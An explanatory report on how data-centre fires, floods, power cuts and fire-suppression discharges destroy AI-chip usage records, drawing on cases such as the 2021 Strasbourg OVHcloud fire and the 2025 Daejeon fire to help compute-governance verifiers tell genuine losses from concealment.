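# Data-centre fires, floods and power failures that destroy AI chip usage records: what verifiers should expect and how to check the claim

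## Usage records for AI chips and the problem a disaster creates

Developers train large AI systems on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs. Training a leading model takes thousands of them working together for weeks or months. The chips are expensive, countable and made in very few factories, so many proposals for regulating AI start from how their owners use them. The basic evidence in these proposals is the usage record, a log of what an accelerator did and when. The operator (the company or state body that runs the data centre) would have to account for its chips' time, and a verifier (a regulator, an inspectorate or a treaty body) would check the account.

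A fire, flood or power failure can destroy a whole building's usage records within hours. The verifier then has to work out whether the loss was an accident or the operator is hiding something, when much of the evidence it would normally use is gone.

### The rules and the records

Some of these rules limit the size of a training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP), and attaches extra duties to such models. A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain size. Other rules concern what a site is used for. For example, an operator might declare that a data centre only answers customers' queries to a chatbot, and the verifier would want to know that it does nothing else.

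In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a verifier must confirm both that the declarations are true and the declared uses permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task depends on complete records, so a gap matters even if all the surviving records are in order.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what a chip might log. Training a neural network adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, step by step, and in a big run each chip holds a slice of them in memory. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy that slice to the operator's long-term storage. It would also compute a short fingerprint of the slice and store it separately. The snapshots can be rare, and Shavit's calculations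 assume one per chip every ten days on average.

A verifier cannot interpret a slice of weights on its own, so the operator would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, consisting of the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. The verifier could then have short stretches of the training re-run, on computers both sides trust, to check that the transcript leads to the logged weights. Each intermediate version may take up terabytes, and the operator must keep them all until the verifier has finished. The full usage record therefore has a tiny part, the logged weights, and a very bulky part, the transcript, and a disaster may well damage one more than the other.

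Baker and colleagues describe another form of record, a certificate that the chip signs cryptographically to confirm which code and data produced a given result. The chips could keep these certificates, or a running count of them, in secure storage so that an operator can't delete any without being noticed. One variant holds them in ordinary memory that must stay powered, so a power cut alone would erase them.

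Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from a coarser record, a registry of chip activity for the whole data centre. In what they call compute accounting, the operator adds up the chip-hours in the registry, the verifier confirms a portion of them, and the operator then argues that too few hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Even an honest operator's declared compute will not exactly match what its chips used. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP that consumed one and a half times as much.

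Verifiers can also use compute accounting to measure the gap a disaster leaves, which is the set of accelerators and hours for which no usable record survives. Shavit puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days. Ten thousand H100s could finish in twelve days at full speed, but real runs are much slower, so a few weeks is more realistic. A gap of ten thousand accelerators for a month is therefore big enough to hide a run that regulators care about, though a gap of ten accelerators for the same period is far too small.

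### Commitments

Operators will not give their model weights and training data to a rival state, or even to their own regulator, if they can avoid it. Instead, the operator usually keeps the record and gives the verifier a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of that record. The fingerprint is computed with a public formula called a hash function. The same record always produces the same fingerprint, any change to the record produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly work out the contents from the fingerprint. When the verifier later asks for the record, it runs the formula on it and checks that the result matches the original fingerprint.

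Shavit allows the fingerprint to be stored in either of two places. It can stay on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or the chip can sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the chip sends it, the chip must wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming work. For routine inspections, the choice depends mostly on convenience and security, and on-chip storage suits data centres cut off from outside networks. But a fire that destroys the chip also destroys any fingerprint stored there, so the verifier still has the fingerprint only if the chip sent it to the server.

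In that case, only a fingerprint of the record survives. It proves that the record existed and stops the operator from passing off a rewritten version as the original, but nobody can use it to reconstruct the record's contents. Recovering those requires a full copy stored off-site, where a disaster at the data centre cannot reach it.

### What exists now

Most of this has not been implemented. The most ambitious idea is on-chip metering, in which tamper-resistant circuits inside the accelerator count its operations. In April 2026 Ansari rated it "requires R&D", a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that logging weights on the chip was one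 to five years away.

The H100 already contains counters for operations, memory accesses and power consumption. Its designers meant them for debugging, though, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an operator that wants to cheat. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that today's GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualise the hardware.

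Until metering arrives, a verifier would have to rely on the logs that data centres already keep. For billing and fraud detection, cloud companies record which accelerators a customer had, for how many chip-hours, how the machines were connected, and how much power and network capacity they used. Ansari classes these records as usable today. But each provider's records cover only its own systems, and none cover organisations that run their own chips. Electricity meters are everywhere and give a rough idea of how hard a site was working, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

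Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the United States requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres in its Validated End User programme, but its general export record-keeping rules do not require such logs. Unlike a usage record, an inventory shows only which chips are in the building, not what they computed. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about site visits in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, where they say that inspectors looking for unauthorised training would probably need chips that log their own activity.

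Governments also have few other sources of evidence. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the UK has set up an independent technical means of checking the computing figures that developers report. For the next few years, a verifier investigating a data-centre fire would therefore ask for billing files and power readings.

### Why one building matters

AI chips break regularly, and any workable regime has to tolerate this. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. These failures are scattered, so when one chip fails, the chips around it keep working and their records stay intact.

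Shavit's scheme tolerates scattered failures well, because the verifier inspects only a random sample of chips and needs just one snapshot from a forbidden run to expose it. On Shavit's figures, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed in thirty days would occupy about 3,900 H100s. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, it would leave more than 11,000 snapshots. At the replacement rate above, one or two of those chips would drop out during the month, which would barely affect the verifier's chance of detecting the run.

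A fire in the hall that housed the run could destroy all of its usage records at once. The host servers that held the full snapshots are in the same racks as the chips. An operator that kept its backups on the premises could lose those too, as some customers of the French hosting company OVHcloud did when a data centre in Strasbourg burned in 2021. Sampling more chips in other buildings does not help, since those chips took no part in the run. The burned chips are also poorly suited to the physical examination that Shavit relies on to catch tampering.

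The main proposals barely address this problem. In a one-sentence footnote, Shavit writes that if a large number of chips belonging to one owner are lost or "destroyed beyond recognition", the verifier can investigate whether the owner is lying to evade oversight. He calls this scenario rare and does not explain how the investigation would work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and sorts their measures into 34 kinds. Five of the eight proposals include reporting of computing use, but none of the 34 kinds covers the loss of records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. It does not address the records those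 chips carried.

Baker and colleagues come closest to a procedure, listing steps for ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, then seek more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In extreme cases it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its computing clusters, and the parties could impose partial penalties. Baker and colleagues had suggestive tip-offs and odd test results in mind, but most of the steps would also apply after a fire.

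A fire makes it harder to treat non-cooperation as evidence of a violation, an approach both proposals draw on. Shavit compares verification to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt, and Baker and colleagues observe that a regime could treat uncooperative behaviour as evidence, as nuclear non-proliferation does. But an operator whose records have burned may be telling the truth when it says it cannot comply. Shavit also assumes that an operator will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and a believable disaster might let it do so.

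### Three explanations for a missing record

Suppose a hall of AI chips burns and the operator reports that six months of usage records were lost. The loss may be accidental and honestly reported. For example, a battery may have failed and started a fire that spread, and the operator's list of missing records matches the machines that burned.

It may instead be an exploited accident. After a real fire that it did not cause, the operator overstates the damage to hide something. For example, the operator might claim that the fire destroyed a neighbouring hall's records, when the servers there had only shut down, because it had used that hall for undeclared work.

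The last possibility is a staged loss, in which someone deliberately causes a disaster to destroy records. For example, an operator might set fire to its own data hall shortly before an inspection.

Proof that a fire took place does not distinguish between an accidental loss, an exploited accident and a staged loss, since all three involve a fire. Proof that the fire began by accident is evidence only against a staged loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the verifier initially gives accidental loss a 90% chance, an exploited accident 8% and a staged loss 2%. Investigators then trace the fire to a faulty battery, a finding that is ten times less likely if the operator set the fire than if it did not. The probability of a staged loss falls to about 0.2%, but that of an exploited accident rises only slightly above 8%, because a faulty battery is as likely in an exploited accident as in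 an accidental loss.

This is easy to overlook because the fire report will often be the most solid document the verifier has. Exploiting a real accident is probably also the more likely of the two dishonest explanations. It requires no planning or arson, only an operator that already had something to hide and was willing to overstate its losses. Evidence about the cause of the fire can't rule it out. The verifier needs to know which racks burned, which records were on them, and whether copies of any of those records were already stored off-site.

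## What major data-centre fires and strikes destroyed, and what survived

Public documents on two fires, at Strasbourg in 2021 and at Daejeon in South Korea in 2025, show which machines burned, what was on them and where the copies were. This section also draws on a fire in New Delhi and drone strikes in the Gulf, both in 2026. None of these events is known to have involved usage records for AI chips. But the servers that would hold such records are just as vulnerable to fire, and these cases give verifiers an idea of what a genuine loss looks like and how often the operator's first account is wrong.

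### Strasbourg, March 2021

OVHcloud ran four data centres, SBG1 to SBG4, on one site in Strasbourg's river port. SBG2 had six levels and wooden floors, and was designed to be open to the outside air to save on cooling. According to *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French state bureau for industrial accidents, an alarm went off at 00:35 on 10 March 2021 in the ground-floor rooms of SBG2 that held the batteries and UPS equipment (the electronics that carry the load when the mains fails). Firefighters arrived at 00:59 and saw electrical arcs. They began spraying the building at 01:28, after OVHcloud had cut its backup power. By 02:14 all of SBG2 was on fire. The crews had the fire under control at 06:45 and put it out at 10:02.

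The fire destroyed all of SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in SBG1. OVHcloud's running recovery log, *Informações mais recentes sobre as nossas instalações de Estrasburgo* (2021), lists 14,046 servers lost in SBG2. The servers in SBG3 and SBG4 did not burn, but they stopped because the firefighters needed the power off across the whole site. SBG3 stood right beside the burning building. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* attributes SBG3's survival to two-hour fire walls, a fire door and the firefighters' water.

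Other measures of the damage are much larger. DCD's *Fire could cost OVHcloud €105 million, IPO filing reveals* (2021) reports that the fire affected about 65,000 customers. OVHcloud counted 120,000 services fully or partly disrupted, and BEA-RI cites public estimates of 3.6 million websites offline at the worst point. These figures don't separate destroyed machines from machines that only lost power, so they are a poor guide to how much data was lost. A verifier measuring a gap in chip-hours needs the list of destroyed servers.

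About a week after the fire, OVHcloud published a service-by-service list of the data it had lost, which Techzine's *OVH shares overview of data lost in fire* summarises. All the public-cloud machines and storage in SBG2 were lost. Several kinds of snapshot and backup burned with the data they were meant to protect. For SBG1, the list includes losses in four rooms (61B, 61C, 62B and 62C), the same number that the fire destroyed in that building. The matching number doesn't prove that these were the burned rooms, but verifiers should look for this kind of agreement, and a claimed loss in a fifth room would need explaining.

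Techzine also reports that nearly all data on rented physical servers was salvageable, which is hard to reconcile with 14,046 destroyed machines. Early loss lists can contain errors or omit whole categories, so a verifier should compare them with later, server-level counts before relying on them.

The same list records losses in OVHcloud's SBG2 building from cloud zones named os-sbg1, os-sbg2 and os-sbg4, so a zone's name did not reliably show which building housed it. When an operator says where its usage records were, the verifier should ask for the room and the rack.

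#### Where the customers' copies were

Backups were an optional extra for most OVHcloud customers. ITPro's *OVH data centre fire shows backups should be standard, founder says* reports that the company's founder, Octave Klaba, said many had wrongly assumed they were included. Customers who paid for a backup could still lose their data, because some options stored the copy in the same data centre rather than a different one, according to BTW Media's report on OVHcloud's stock-market filing.

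The chess website Lichess had a backup in another data centre but lost the 24 hours of puzzle history written since its last copy. Most of its affected features came back quickly, although it expected its opening explorer, a database of several terabytes, to take a couple of days. The makers of the online game Rust lost 25 servers to fire, and some players' saved data was permanently lost, the journalist Michael Behr reported.

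France Bati Courtage, which runs a network of building-work brokers, lost both its server and its backups in the fire because they were in the same building, according to the Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole's *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023* (2023), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against OVHcloud. The company had paid for automatic daily backups. OVHcloud's sales material promised to replicate each backup three times, and the contract described the backup storage as physically isolated from the infrastructure that held the company's server. The company had to rebuild its websites from old data it happened to have kept. OVHcloud did not tell it that the backups were gone until 3 April, 24 days after the fire.

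Bluepad, a software company, lost its data even though OVHcloud recovered its backup server after the fire. Blocks and Files reports that Bluepad had its live data in SBG1 and its backup on a second server in SBG2, although OVHcloud told the company after the fire that both had been in SBG2. OVHcloud's engineers restarted the recovered server with clean-up scripts still active, and the scripts deleted the backup.

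Bluepad did lose its backup, but it would have been wrong to say the fire destroyed it. Usage records are at the same risk because many logging systems also delete old entries automatically. A verifier should therefore ask the operator not to restart any surviving machine until someone has copied its disks. The verifier should also accept that an honest operator can destroy records while rushing to restore services.

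OVHcloud's email customers fared best. The company said in *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021), a daily log for its American customers, that its Email Pro service had lost no messages. BTW Media explains that OVHcloud backed up some of the services it managed, including mail, but customers who rented bare servers had to arrange their own backups. An AI developer that rents accelerators may also have to arrange its own, so a verifier would need to know whether the developer or the cloud company was responsible for keeping the usage records.

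#### Recovery

OVHcloud restarted SBG3 on 18 March. The next day smoke appeared in a battery room in SBG1, and the company cut the power to SBG1 and SBG4 again, which delayed the work until 22 March. By the end of the month all of SBG4's physical servers were back. On 23 April, 44 days after the fire, OVHcloud counted 113,000 of the 120,000 affected services as fully recovered.

Some data was intact but inaccessible for the first weeks after the fire. OVHcloud kept many backups on its public-cloud storage, and customers of the storage system in SBG3 could not read their files until the evening of 29 March. An operator that says ten days after a fire that it cannot produce its records may well be right. A verifier should treat "not available yet" as a separate claim from "destroyed", and set a date to ask again, until the operator either recovers the records or confirms that they are lost.

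In OVHcloud's tables, "recovered" often meant that the customer had received a replacement server in another data centre, without the old disks. The company built nearly 18,000 new servers within weeks, so a customer could have a working service again while its old data was still missing.

Meanwhile, the cleanup moved and altered physical evidence. OVHcloud cleaned soot from up to 700 servers a day in SBG3. By 29 March it had also shipped 1,212 machines from two rooms of SBG1 to its factory at Croix in northern France, where staff cleaned and tested them and replaced damaged parts. By then they had fitted 216 of them with new power supplies and casings. Of those, 87 worked, 107 were still being tested, and 22 were out of order or waiting for repair. OVHcloud then sent the working machines to racks in other buildings, and by 1 April it was dismantling SBG1. A verifier who arrived that week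 would have found many of the surviving servers in a different building from the one they were in during the fire, some with new parts.

None of this was improper, since customers wanted their servers back, but it means an inspector has perhaps one or two weeks to record which machine stood where, ideally by serial number. OVHcloud's public status page tracked the restart by room and rack. A similar log would let a verifier check an operator's list of missing records against the machines that later restarted.

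Some of the building's own records survived the fire. The investigators had video of the first minutes in both power rooms, data from the fire-alarm system, and temperature and humidity readings from sensors on the UPS. When they asked for the UPS's electrical readings, OVHcloud replied that it did not have them. BEA-RI does not suggest that the company was hiding anything. Missing logs are common after a fire, so a verifier who treated each one as suspicious would suspect nearly every operator that had a fire.

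### Daejeon, September 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service hosts the central government's computer systems at three sites, in Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu. On 26 September 2025, workers in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement, to separate them from the computers, when one battery sparked and caught fire. The fire burned out a single server room, 7-1. All 709 government systems at the centre stopped, according to the national AI strategy committee's review of the disaster, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026).

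The South Korean data-centre fire affected 709 government systems, according to a corrected count that the government gave on 9 October, 13 days after the fire (Asia Business Daily, *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). Many reports give the government's first count, 647. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* divides that count into 96 systems that the fire destroyed and 551 that staff shut down to protect them from the heat. If 96 is still correct, the other 613 systems had only stopped, about six for every one destroyed.

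The agency therefore needed nearly two weeks to establish how many of its systems were down. South Korea's state auditors later found that it had also underestimated the damage, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The agency got the numbers wrong even though it needed money and staff for the recovery and so had every reason to report the full damage.

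So a change in the operator's figures during the first few weeks is weak evidence of dishonesty. The direction of the change matters more. At Daejeon the correction added systems that had stopped, which anyone could confirm by trying to use them. An operator would be harder to believe if it kept adding machines to the list of those destroyed after inspectors had begun asking about them.

#### The drive without a backup

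An interior ministry source quoted by BEST Magazine said that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had an online or offline backup. The exception was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' work files, up to 30 gigabytes per official. Within a week of the fire, the government judged these files hard to recover because nobody had backed them up, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

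Estimates of how many people used it differ. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* gives 125,000 officials, while MLex's *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* gives about 750,000. The larger figure is close to the total number of national civil servants, so it probably counts everyone entitled to an account. If there were 125,000 users, each would have lost about seven gigabytes on average.

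The ministry source said that G-Drive was too large to back up. That is technically doubtful, since its 858 terabytes would fit on 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. OVHcloud supplied more than five times that much replacement storage for just one product line in the first three weeks after the Strasbourg fire. The obstacle was more likely cost, or a decision that the files were not important enough to back up.

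An AI developer that had lost the bulky transcripts of its training runs could easily make the same excuse. If each intermediate version of a model took up two terabytes, G-Drive's 858 terabytes would hold about 430 of them. An operator could in good faith have copied its small logs off-site and left its transcripts in the building that burned. The verifier can check such a claim by looking at how the operator backed up its other large files before the fire. If it kept off-site copies of those, it would be odd for it not to have copied the transcripts too.

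A backup preserves data but doesn't provide a computer to run it on. Organisations that want to keep operating after a disaster also keep standby servers at another site, which is called disaster recovery. According to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, only 4.3% of the systems at Daejeon had disaster recovery, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. The same report said that 352 systems, roughly half of those at the centre, had a remote backup. The ministry's 95 backups may therefore include some that were in the same building and survived because the fire stayed in one room.

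Recovery took 95 days. About 27% of the systems were running again by 9 October. By 31 October the agency had restored 631 of the 709, including all 40 top-priority systems, Asia Business Daily reported. The agency had 693 working at Daejeon by 14 November. It moved the other 16 to Daegu, where the last of them resumed service on 30 December.

Those figures count systems, as OVHcloud's counted services. G-Drive was one of the 709, so the official total of restored systems includes one whose old files the government had nearly given up on recovering. In late October the agency's director said there had been no significant data loss. That may fairly describe the 95 systems with backups, but it leaves out G-Drive, the largest loss. A verifier should ask for an account of each set of records, with the date of the newest surviving entry, because every system can be restored while the records the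 verifier needs are still missing.

### New Delhi and the Gulf, 2026

In June 2026 a fire broke out in a battery room at a New Delhi data centre belonging to STT GDC, which rents out data-centre space. The fire disrupted Google Cloud, and one customer feared losing 20 years of data. That fear is weaker evidence than a confirmed loss, because the owner of the data may not know for weeks what has survived, as at Strasbourg.

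Few servers stay in use for 20 years, so an archive that old must have moved from machine to machine. A fire lasting hours could still erase all of it if the only copy was in one place. The length of a gap in usage records likewise depends on how far back the operator kept records only in the affected building. An operator that stored three years of logs only on site could lose all three years in one night, including the history of chips it had since moved elsewhere.

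In March 2026, drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain disabled two of the three zones in one region. AWS, the largest cloud company, groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into zones. The zones have separate power and cooling and stand some kilometres apart, so a fire or power fault in one should leave the others running. Many customers therefore keep a second copy of their data in a neighbouring zone, but strikes like these can disable both zones.

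A customer with copies in only those two zones would have lost access to both at once. Separating zones protects against accidents, which rarely strike two buildings on the same day, but it works less well against a large flood or earthquake, or an attacker who chooses several targets in one area. Strikes hit sites of the Russian internet company Yandex in autumn 2026, as well as those in the Gulf. A verifier that wants records to survive a war would need copies in another region, preferably in another country.

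### The pattern across the cases

The fires at Strasbourg and Daejeon are especially informative because each hit many datasets at once, and those datasets had different copying arrangements. The table compares the two fires and adds the situation of an AWS customer who had relied on the two disabled zones.

| Data | Where the second copy was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess puzzle history, Strasbourg | Another data centre | Lost the last 24 hours |
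| France Bati Courtage websites, Strasbourg | Same building | Lost both copies; rebuilt from old data |
| Bluepad project data, Strasbourg | Second server on the same site | Backup survived the fire, then deleted at restart |
| Rust player data, Strasbourg | No surviving copy | Some of it lost for good |
| 95 destroyed government systems, Daejeon | Online or offline backups, some perhaps on site | Systems restored within 95 days |
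| G-Drive, Daejeon | No backup | 858 terabytes judged hard to recover |
| Data held only in the two disabled AWS zones | Neighbouring zone | Both copies out of reach at once |

Permanent loss depended more on where the copies were kept than on the size of the fire. The Strasbourg fire destroyed a six-level building, and Lichess lost a day of puzzle history. The Daejeon fire burned out one room, and at least 125,000 officials lost their work files. Another 95 systems that it destroyed could be restored from backups.

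The size of a fire still matters when backups are kept nearby. A backup in the next room would probably have survived the Daejeon fire, but it would have burned in SBG2. The sample is small and biased towards bad outcomes, because customers who lost everything went to court or to the press, while most who restored a backup had no reason to mention it.

Verifiers can therefore judge what should be missing better from how the operator backed up its records before the disaster than from photographs of the damage. If the operator sent a copy to another region every night, it should lose only about a day of records even if the whole building is destroyed, and a claim to have lost six months would need a separate explanation. If it kept every copy on the premises, a fire in a single room could explain the loss of all its records.

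## What floods, power failures and fire-suppression systems do to stored records

A fire can destroy everything in a room, but most floods, power failures and discharges of fire-suppression gas damage only some of the equipment. Water damages the equipment it touches, a power cut erases data that a machine had not finished saving, and the noise of a gas discharge can wreck hard disks but leave nearby processors working. A verifier who knows these patterns can judge whether the loss an operator reports fits the claimed cause.

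### Floods and leaks

Many data centres keep their batteries, switchgear and fuel pumps in the basement or on the ground floor, with the servers above, so rising water tends to cut the power before it reaches any records. When Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in October 2012, water in basements disabled the pumps that supplied diesel to generators upstairs, and data centres on dry floors lost power. During the floods in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in May 2024, public bodies switched off data centres as the water rose. In cases like these, customers lose service, sometimes for days, but the data stays on the disks.

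A verifier should check whether the water rose high enough to reach the storage. A flooded basement can explain why servers on the fourth floor stopped, but not why their disks are unreadable.

Leaks are less predictable, because pipes also run above server rooms. Google Cloud (2023) describes in detail a leak in Paris that April. Water escaped from a cooling pipe in a part of the building Google did not occupy, ran down into Google's server room and also entered a UPS room, where a fire started. Google's engineers learned of the leak after 45 minutes. Within three hours of the leak's start, they had switched off the whole server cluster beneath it, which held 55% of the storage volumes in that cloud zone. Firefighters later ordered the power to the entire building to be shut off.

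Water and greasy soot contaminated the cluster. Cleaners took the racks apart, washed the equipment and reassembled it. Engineers then switched it on in stages over several days. They recovered all the data and scrapped the cluster. Switching the machines off early probably helped, because water can short-circuit a running server.

An operator can write off a whole cluster without losing a single record, so the verifier should ask for separate proof that the servers were scrapped and that the records were lost. It should also ask the operator to have wet or sooty disks cleaned and read before anyone disposes of them.

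The Paris leak also disrupted storage in buildings that stayed dry. Google's region had three buildings with separate power and cooling, and a database that many services relied on should have had one copy in each. Two of the three copies were mistakenly in the building that lost power, so the database stopped for nearly 14 hours. Of the storage volumes that Google mirrors between buildings, 79% had a copy in the affected building, and these became read-only while the database was down.

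A usage log on one of those volumes would have received no new entries in that time, even if the accelerators writing to it were in a dry building. A flood can therefore explain a gap in records from accelerators in other buildings, but the gap should begin when the shared storage system failed and end when it came back. Other customers of that storage should have had the same interruption.

### Power failures

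Accelerators can't compute without power, so a complete blackout leaves no usage to record. A power failure at one of Google's data centres in Frankfurt in October 2024 caused less than eight hours of disruption, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP services impacted in the europe-west3-c zone* (2024). If an operator reports a similar blackout, the verifier mainly needs to confirm that the accelerators were off for as long as the logs are blank. The verifier should be more careful if the logging servers lost power while the accelerators kept running.

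Some fires cause this kind of outage too. The Stack's *Data centre fire knocks IBM's cloud service offline* (2026) describes a 12-hour fire near Amsterdam in May 2026 that interrupted IBM's cloud, with no reports of damage to servers or data carriers.

However, a power cut can erase the most recent records. A new log entry goes into the server's memory, then usually into a small cache on the drive, and then into permanent storage. The server's memory loses its contents when the power fails, and so does the cache unless the drive has backup power. If the logging software saves its entries once an hour, a power cut can erase up to an hour of entries.

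#### Testing drives by cutting their power

Software can request confirmation from a drive that data is in permanent storage, but these confirmations have not always been accurate. Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault*, tested this on 15 solid-state drives (SSDs) from five manufacturers, with two hard disks for comparison. SSDs hold data as electric charge in flash memory chips.

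The researchers filled each drive with known data, wrote to it heavily, and cut its power at a random moment with a purpose-built circuit. Every four-kilobyte entry contained a checksum, a timestamp and its intended location on the drive, so after restarting the drive they could tell which entries were damaged, missing or out of order. They cut the power more than 3,000 times.

Thirteen of the 15 SSDs failed in some way. Eight lost entries or saved them in the wrong order, although the computer had sent a command to save each one before continuing. Their average number of detectable errors per power cut ranged from 0.2 to 991. Three drives returned entries with random errors, and three left some entries half new and half old. The most expensive drives were among those with half-written entries. One of the two hard disks also lost or misordered entries.

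Even 991 missing entries would total only about four megabytes, all of it written shortly before the power failed. But one SSD lost access to a third of its data after eight power cuts, and another stopped working altogether after 136.

Two ruined drives in more than 3,000 power cuts is roughly one per 1,500, so at that rate a single cut in a hall with 1,500 SSDs would ruin about one of them. The estimate is crude because the drives dated from 2009 to 2012 and the repeated cuts may have worn them down. A hall where all the drives are the same faulty model could also lose many at once. But an operator that blames a power cut for the loss of every drive in a hall should be able to name the fault, and the verifier can have a laboratory test surviving drives of the same model.

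Researchers have since applied the 2013 method to dozens of SSDs and found several of the same kinds of failure, according to *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (Zheng, Zhang and Dajani, 2025). The number of errors seemed to depend on the operating system version, so a laboratory checking an operator's claim should use the version the operator had.

Ahmadian, Taheri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives*, tested six SSDs with an ordinary power supply, whose voltage falls gradually as it would in a real outage. A power cut could corrupt data up to about 700 milliseconds after the drive had confirmed saving it. Small writes failed more often than large ones, which puts logs at greater risk because they usually consist of many short entries. Drives that were only reading lost no data. That result applies to last month's usage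 records, because nobody should be rewriting them.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2022 test in which consumer SSDs from SK Hynix and Sabrent lost data they had confirmed as saved, while drives from Samsung and Western Digital kept theirs. It also describes a software fault that became known in 2018. After a failed write, Linux could report success to the PostgreSQL database on a second attempt, even though the data had never reached the disk. An operator may therefore sincerely believe it saved records that were never stored or were later lost.

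Many data-centre SSDs contain capacitors that store enough energy to finish pending writes if the power fails. These help but don't always work, since two of the four protected drives in the 2013 experiment still failed. A verifier can look up whether the operator's drives have these capacitors.

#### Lightning in Belgium

The best evidence from a working data centre comes from August 2015, when four lightning strikes on the local grid briefly cut power to Google's storage systems in Belgium. The systems had backup batteries, but some could still lose power if their batteries were drained repeatedly. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Persistent Disk issue in europe-west1-b* (2015), about 5% of the standard disk volumes in the zone returned at least one error over the following four days. Less than 0.000001% of the storage space was permanently lost, or under ten megabytes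 per petabyte. The lost data had been written recently, and customers could still restore older snapshots.

After a power failure, an operator might truthfully report errors on one volume in 20, but nearly all of that data should be available again within days.

#### When a power cut can explain more

Records held only in powered memory, like the signed certificates in one of Baker and colleagues' designs, are an exception. A power failure would erase everything recorded since the operator last copied them elsewhere, which could be weeks of records. The verifier needs to know before any outage which records the operator keeps this way, because afterwards the operator has a reason to claim that more of them were.

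A power failure should also be visible in the training transcript. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) note in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that a major power failure at an AI training site could be expensive because of lost work. An interrupted run normally resumes from its last saved version, so its transcript should contain a restart soon after the power returned. If the transcript continues without a break through the reported failure, either the transcript or the report of the failure is wrong.

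### Fire-suppression gas

Water can ruin electronics, so many data centres put out fires with an inert gas such as nitrogen or argon. Cylinders hold the gas at 200 to 300 times atmospheric pressure. When the alarm triggers, the gas rushes out through nozzles and lowers the oxygen level in the room until the fire goes out. The gas leaves no residue, but it makes an extremely loud noise as it escapes.

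In September 2016 ING Bank tested the fire-suppression system at its main data centre in Bucharest. The pressure was higher than expected, and the noise went above 130 decibels, the most the bank's equipment could measure. Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center* reports that the noise destroyed dozens of hard disks. Customers could not use their debit cards or online banking for ten hours, and the bank had to run from its backup site. ING said that the discharge had affected several servers as well as its storage equipment, perhaps because those servers contained hard disks.

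In April 2018 a fire-suppression gas system went off by mistake in a room that the stock-exchange company Nasdaq rented at a DigiPlex data centre near Stockholm. The noise disabled many of the hundreds of servers there, according to Janita (2018), in *Nasdaq operated stock exchanges in Europe halted by fire extinguisher sound*. Trading stopped in several Nordic and Baltic countries until the early afternoon. Quartz's *A loud noise damaged Nasdaq's servers* adds that there was no fire and that the discharge affected no other customer in the building. Nasdaq (2018) announced two days later that it would keep running its main systems from a second site, and it could not yet say when it would return to the damaged one.

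Investigators took some days to trace the disk failures to the noise of the gas discharge, according to The Register's *Noise from blast of gas destroys Digiplex data depot disk drives* (2018). An operator that can't immediately explain why its disks failed after a discharge may not know yet.

#### How noise stops a disk

A hard disk stores data in magnetic tracks on spinning platters, and a small head moves across them to read and write. Two IBM experts quoted by Motherboard say the head must stay less than a millionth of an inch from the centre of the track. Loud noise shakes the disk and pushes the head off course.

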